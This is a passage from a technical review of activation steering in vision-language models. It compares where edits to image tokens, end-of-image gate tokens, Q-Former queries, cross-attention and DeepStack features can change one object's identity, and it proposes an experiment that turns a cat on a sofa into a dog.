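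This vector changes whether the model relies on the image or its prior knowledge, without changing the content of either. For a picture of a blue banana, it can switch the answer between "blue" and "yellow", but not to "red". If a separate edit successfully changes a cat on a sofa to a dog, the model may still answer "cat" because cats lie on sofas more often than dogs do. The vector might help the model use that edit, but it can't change the cat to a dog itself.

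Li and colleagues also replaced each picture with a sentence stating the same thing. With written instructions, models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture only 45.7% of the time, but they ignored the two about equally well. Steering was also less successful with pictures than with sentences in all six models. Both edits changed only the last token and no image tokens, so the number of image tokens steered can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the sentence states the surprising fact outright while the model has to work it out from the picture.

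### Choosing a site for the cat on the sofa

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 receives the photograph before the question, and we want the model to treat the cat on the sofa as a dog while still treating the one on the rug as a cat. The question's words are a poor place to make this change, and the reliance vector doesn't specify any content, so the remaining option is to steer the image tokens for the cat on the sofa.

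A segmentation model can outline the cat. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) assigns each image token to the class that covers most of its patch, which could give the 48 patches used so far. But that method labels classes and would group both cats together, so the experimenter needs a segmentation that separates individual animals. Edge patches, where the sofa covers more than the cat does, are also worth testing because an object's outer layer of tokens was enough for models to name it. Reasonable choices for S are therefore the 48 patches, every patch the cat touches, and the 80 patches that include one full ring.

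Every patch in S can receive the same vector. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens within an object's outline, the models named the object as well as before, so the edit probably doesn't need one direction for the head and another for the paws. The best source for the vector would be pairs of photographs that differ only in the animal:

v = mean over pairs of (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} (h_i, dog picture − h_i, cat picture)

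The first layers to try are 1 to 5, where one-vector steering worked in LLaVA-1.5, followed by later layers up to about 10, where image tokens lost half of their influence on multiple-choice answers. For Qwen 2.5 VL with the question first, middle and late layers are also worth trying.

To compare different choices of S fairly, the experimenter should raise α separately for each until the sofa animal becomes a dog in, say, half of a set of test photographs, and then compare what else changed. Four controls would make the result interpretable:

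- Ask what animal is on the rug, and record the probability of "dog" as well as the answer. Also check whether the description still mentions the sofa, the rug and the window.
- Add the vector to the rug cat's patches instead. The rug cat should now become a dog and the sofa cat should stay a cat.
- Add the vector to a block of 48 patches on the wall, which should leave both cats unchanged.
- Add a random vector of the same length to the sofa cat's patches. This is the counterpart of the irrelevant deletions that Son and colleagues used, and its effect should be subtracted.

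Before trying a steering vector, the experimenter should copy the activations of the 48 tokens from the matching dog photograph into the cat run at the same layer. Because these activations come from a real dog image rather than an approximate direction, this test helps show whether a steering failure comes from the choice of site or from the vector.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
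| The vector works at 48 patches and spares the rug cat | The spread over patches doesn't prevent a targeted edit |
| It works at 80 patches but not at 48 | The encoder has moved some of the cat's identity into neighbouring patches |
| It works only at all 576, and the rug cat changes too | The effect isn't tied to the cat's location |
| Copying the 48 tokens works, but the vector fails | The site is right and the direction or strength is wrong |
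| Copying the 48 tokens fails too | The answer depends on other tokens, or the layer is too late |

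## Comparing models that spread visual information with models that concentrate it

If spreading an image over hundreds of tokens makes steering imprecise, models that gather the image into one token should be easier to steer precisely. The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison by Serra and colleagues, first posted in December 2024 and presented in revised form at NeurIPS 2025. They found that editing a single token can be an easy way to change how a model interprets a picture. But they changed the whole picture's meaning at once, which is a different task from turning one of two cats into a dog.

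### The end-of-image token as a gate

Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch to produce both text and images. LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5, attaches a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. Serra and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the text positions from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. The table gives scores on 2,000 examples each of captioning COCO photographs and of VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures.

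| Model | Captions: nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Questions: nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

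Chameleon-34B is the clearest case of a model that concentrates visual information in one token. Its captions were barely worse when the text could not attend to the image tokens but could still attend to the end-of-image token after them. The same block cut Chameleon-7B's caption score by almost half, so some visual information in that model reaches the text without passing through the end-of-image token. Emu3 fits the pattern less well, because blocking the image tokens hurt its answers to questions more than blocking the end-of-image token did.

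LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero on VQAv2 questions probably overstates how much it depends on the image tokens. Many of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that couldn't see the picture should still guess some correctly. A zero suggests that the knockout also stopped the model from giving proper answers.

Serra and colleagues also measured which tokens hold the image's meaning. For each ImageNet picture, they found the pictures with the most similar activations at a given token and checked what share belonged to the same class. In Chameleon-7B, this share exceeded 0.4 at the end-of-image token from layer 9 onward, while the average for ordinary image tokens peaked at about 0.2 and fell below 0.1 from layer 15. In LLaVA-OneVision, the image tokens stayed above 0.4 throughout, and the end-of-image token started at about 0.2 and declined.

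Anyone choosing a token by attention weight alone would have chosen the wrong one. In layers 8 to 11 of Chameleon-7B, the 32nd image token received over 60% of the text's attention to the image. But it held almost no information about the class, and blocking it changed no score by more than 0.01.

### Changing the animal with one token

For the steering test, Serra and colleagues chose 20 kinds of animal from ImageNet, with 100 pictures of each, and grouped them into ten pairs, such as flamingo and great grey owl. They showed each model a picture of one animal, followed by the words "This animal is a". At one layer, they replaced the activation of the end-of-image token with the activation from a picture of the other animal. At the best layers, the new animal became a more likely completion than the original in about 90% of cases in the Chameleon models and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision,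 the swap had no measurable effect.

Swaps in the first layers did nothing because the end-of-image token had not yet gathered the image's content. They worked best from about 30% of the way through the network. In Chameleon, they lost most of their effect after about 70%, by which point the information had moved to the last text position.

The failure in LLaVA-OneVision is weak evidence of how hard that model is to steer, because its end-of-image token has little effect on its answers. Swapping all of its image tokens would be a fairer comparison, and in the experiments on recoloured objects, that kind of swap changed 67% of its answers. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models, but the 67% shows that a model without a gate can be redirected through its image tokens. The gate clearly reduces the search for positions, since S shrinks from hundreds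 of tokens to one.

Serra and colleagues describe their edits as fine-grained. The edits change few tokens, but their effect on the content may not be so narrow. The researchers prompted the model only for the animal, and their score compared only the two animals' names. Some pairs were as different as an alligator and a camel. If the swap also replaced a river with a desert, the test wouldn't have detected it.

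Such a replacement is likely, because the end-of-image token seems to summarize the whole scene. COCO photographs with similar activations at this token also tended to have similar captions. Copying the token from a picture of a dog in a kennel might therefore remove the sofa along with the cat. The experimenter could instead add a "dog" minus "cat" direction, but with only one position to edit, the direction itself would have to specify "the animal on the sofa". The binding results of Huang and colleagues suggest that such a direction may be hard to find in a summary token.

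In a gated model, editing an object's own image tokens before information from them reaches the gate may be a better way to change that object alone. In Chameleon-7B, the gate is the end-of-image token, which gathers most of its information between layers 5 and 10. Editing the cat's tokens before layer 5 might produce a summary with a dog on the sofa and a cat on the rug. This remains untested because the swaps changed only the end-of-image token.

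### What produces the gate

The gated models differ from LLaVA-OneVision in at least three ways that could matter. Their language models were trained on images and text together from the start, they generate images as well as text, and they receive images as low-level codes. A network called a VQ-GAN assigns each small area of the picture an entry from a fixed list, chosen so that another network can rebuild the pixels. These codes describe colour and texture, so Chameleon itself has to identify a cat in the picture. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, SigLIP, was trained to match images with text, so its output already contains much of the information about what the picture shows.

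Serra and colleagues tested more models, which helps narrow down the causes:

| Model | Language model first trained on text | Image input | Generates images | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | No | Low-level codes | Yes | Yes |
| Emu3 | No | Low-level codes | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Janus | Yes | Text-aligned features | Yes | No |
| VILA-U | Yes | Text-aligned codes | Yes | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | Text-aligned features | No | No |
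| Pixtral | Yes | Features from its own encoder | No | No |

Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no gate, so generating images isn't enough to produce a gate. This comparison can't separate the other two explanations, because both gated models lack a text-trained language model and use low-level codes.

Models that read raw image patches without a vision encoder, but start from a text-trained language model, could help separate them. *PACE* (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model of this kind. When the model kept only a quarter of its image tokens, its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose slightly from 69.7 to 70.7, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 78.4 to 69.1. The model may have already collected the image's content elsewhere, or its image tokens may repeat one another. The comparison may also reflect how well the token-reduction method suits each model. The method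 was designed for models without an encoder, and Qwen3-VL lost 35% of its score on a test of visual mathematics even when it kept three quarters of its tokens.

Finetuning offers a cleaner comparison, since it can change the gate while leaving the rest of the design alone. Serra and colleagues finetuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 with the end-of-image token masked, so that information could reach the text only from the image tokens. They used LoRA and only 15,000 examples, half from LLaVA's instruction data and half from VQAv2. This spread the information over the image tokens. The gate is therefore something the model learned and can replace with fairly little training, rather than a fixed consequence of low-level codes or of training from scratch.

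The finetuned models would be ideal for a steering test, because the same model exists in a concentrated and a spread version. An experimenter could try to change one of two cats in an image, choosing the best place to intervene in each version, and compare the damage to the rest of the description. But the published steering results all come from models that still had their gates, so it is still unknown whether spreading the information made Chameleon harder to steer.

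Later work on models that generate images hasn't answered this either. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered three newer models by adding a vector to every token the models generated, rather than to a gate. The models wrote text or drew pictures from a prompt, so the experiments didn't test how models understand existing photographs.

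The form of the image tokens seems to affect how well steering vectors work. Zeng and colleagues edited each of 100 pictures towards opposite values of a concept, such as happy and sad, and averaged the differences in activations over all image tokens to get a steering vector. They scored steering from 0 to 1 by how often a language model could identify the intended change across a range of strengths. Vectors from pictures scored 0.83 on average at the middle layers of UniAR, whose image tokens come from a text-aligned encoder, but 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, whose tokens encode pixels. They applied the vector to every generated image token in all three models, so skipped positions can't explain the difference.

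Moving objects left or right was the least successful kind of steering. Vectors taken from sentences also mostly failed at it, so averaging over the image can't be the only cause of the poor results.

### A few learned query tokens

BLIP-2 reduces the number of image tokens in another way. It uses a network called a Q-Former, which has 32 learned queries, between its vision encoder and its language model. Each query collects information from across the image through attention, and the language model receives the 32 results instead of hundreds of patches.

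An experimenter therefore has far fewer positions to edit but can no longer match each one to a part of the picture. *Slot-VLM* (2024) examined two images and found that the same query attended to different regions in different attention heads, with no obvious sign that separate queries had separate meanings. Two images are a small sample, but nothing in the design requires one query to represent the cat on the sofa and another the cat on the rug. To target one cat by its location, the experimenter would have to edit the encoder's patches before the Q-Former combines them.

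Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the same method to InstructBLIP, which builds on BLIP-2, and to LLaVA-1.5. They took the activation t of an object's name in the language model and changed every image token that pointed partly in its direction:

h_i ← h_i − α ((h_i · t) / ‖t‖²) t, if h_i · t > 0

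With α = 1, this removes the token's component along t, and larger values reverse it. The researchers used 1.5 for InstructBLIP, which reverses the component and halves its size, and 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverses it and makes it two and a half times as large. They tried to remove each object the models had mentioned in captions of 5,000 COCO photographs.

| Model | Layer edited | Hallucinated objects removed | Real objects removed |
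|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 1 | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19 | 86.0% | 6.9% |

The number of image tokens made almost no difference to removing objects that weren't in the picture. Real objects were more than twice as easy to remove in InstructBLIP, but its smaller number of tokens may not be the reason. The two models were edited at very different depths, and by layer 19 LLaVA has probably copied much of a real object's identity to its text positions. Jiang and colleagues also chose the settings based on their effect on hallucinated objects. The more telling result is that real objects survived at least five times out of six even with only a few image tokens to edit.

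Because the method edits every token, it can't distinguish two objects with the same name. LLaVA at least offers a way to narrow the edit. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to outline objects in its image tokens, and chose LLaVA because its encoder keeps the layout of the patches. In this respect, having hundreds of tokens helps with targeted steering.

### Cross-attention layers

Llama 3.2 Vision keeps image tokens outside the language model's own sequence. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), it combines features from several encoder layers and feeds them to the language model through cross-attention layers spaced evenly through the network. The encoder produces 1,601 vectors, so the image is still spread over many positions.

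*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how a cross-attention layer adds a weighted sum of the patches' vectors to each text position. The effect of steering therefore still depends on how much attention the steered patches receive, and the cat's patches are again a natural place to steer. But this design differs from LLaVA in three ways. First, the attention weights add up to 1 over the image alone, so a long prompt doesn't dilute the edit within that layer. Second, if steering the whole image with αv raises every patch's score equally, the weights don't change, so a gain can't come from attending more to the image and less to the text. Third, the patches don't attend to one another inside the language model, so an edit to the cat can't spread to the rug through later image tokens. However, the encoder has already mixed information between patches, and the text positions can still carry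 the change from layer to layer.

No one appears to have tested this site properly. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), an early study of BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, applied noise to the image's patch vectors and restored activations one at a time in the network that reads the question. This method traces where visual information arrives in the text but doesn't identify which patches it came from.

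Liu and colleagues studied hallucination circuits in Llama 3.2 Vision and in four models that put image tokens in the main sequence. The Llama component that most strongly favoured correct answers was one of its eight cross-attention layers. When the researchers scaled down the attention and feed-forward components associated with hallucination, false reports of objects fell by 76% in Llama, the largest drop among the five models, and by 40% in LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components in Llama raised its hallucination rate by 7.2 points.

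These edits change how a whole component behaves, whatever the picture contains, so they can't turn one cat into a dog. They also reveal a difficulty that fewer image positions wouldn't solve, because the hallucination signal is spread over multiple directions within each component. In the models where Liu and colleagues tried it, removing a single averaged direction from the same components didn't reduce hallucination. The strongest direction in each component accounted for only 45 to 69% of the variation in the signal.

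### Features added at several layers

Qwen3-VL and other models based on the DeepStack design add extra image features at the same positions as the original image tokens, but at later layers. An experimenter therefore has to choose the layer where features enter as well as a set of patches. In the original DeepStack model, the extra features provide a higher-resolution view of the picture.

Du and colleagues tested which entry point controls the answer by supplying features from their recoloured photographs at only one of them. For example, the tokens covering a bus might come from a blue version at the input while the later features came from the original red one. The table gives the share of answers about the edited object that changed to "blue".

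| Model | Edited at the input only | Edited at the later layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74% | 0% |
| DeepStack | 5% | 63% |

The entry point that works for editing Qwen3-VL is almost useless in DeepStack, and vice versa. This difference remained when the researchers matched the sizes of the edits at the two entry points. Granite Vision, a third model with this design, responded to edits at both, slightly more strongly at the later layers.

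The experiment is also good evidence that an edit can target one object in a model with many image tokens. The researchers changed only the tokens overlapping the object's box, and at most four answers about the other object changed in any condition. Many of the answers about the other object were already "blue", which makes the test easier to pass. But in synthetic pictures, moving the edited features to the other object's position moved the effect to that object. Like an activation swap, the method doesn't test whether a steering vector would work at the same site.

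A model can start to rely on an unused entry point if the other one is degraded. In synthetic pictures of striped shapes, conflicting features at the later layers changed 20% of Qwen3-VL 32B's answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Similarly, if a steering vector weakens "cat" at the input without producing a convincing dog, the unedited later features might restore the cat. On photographs, though, lowering the contrast at the input hardly increased the later features' effect on Qwen3-VL's answers.

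In DeepStack, removing visual features would not have reliably shown which ones to edit. On questions about objects' attributes, the model scored 79.5% with all features present, 77.9% without the features that enter later, and 76.1% without the input features, so either set was nearly enough by itself. But when the two sets disagreed about an object's colour, the model usually followed the later features, so editing only the input features would have changed one answer in twenty.
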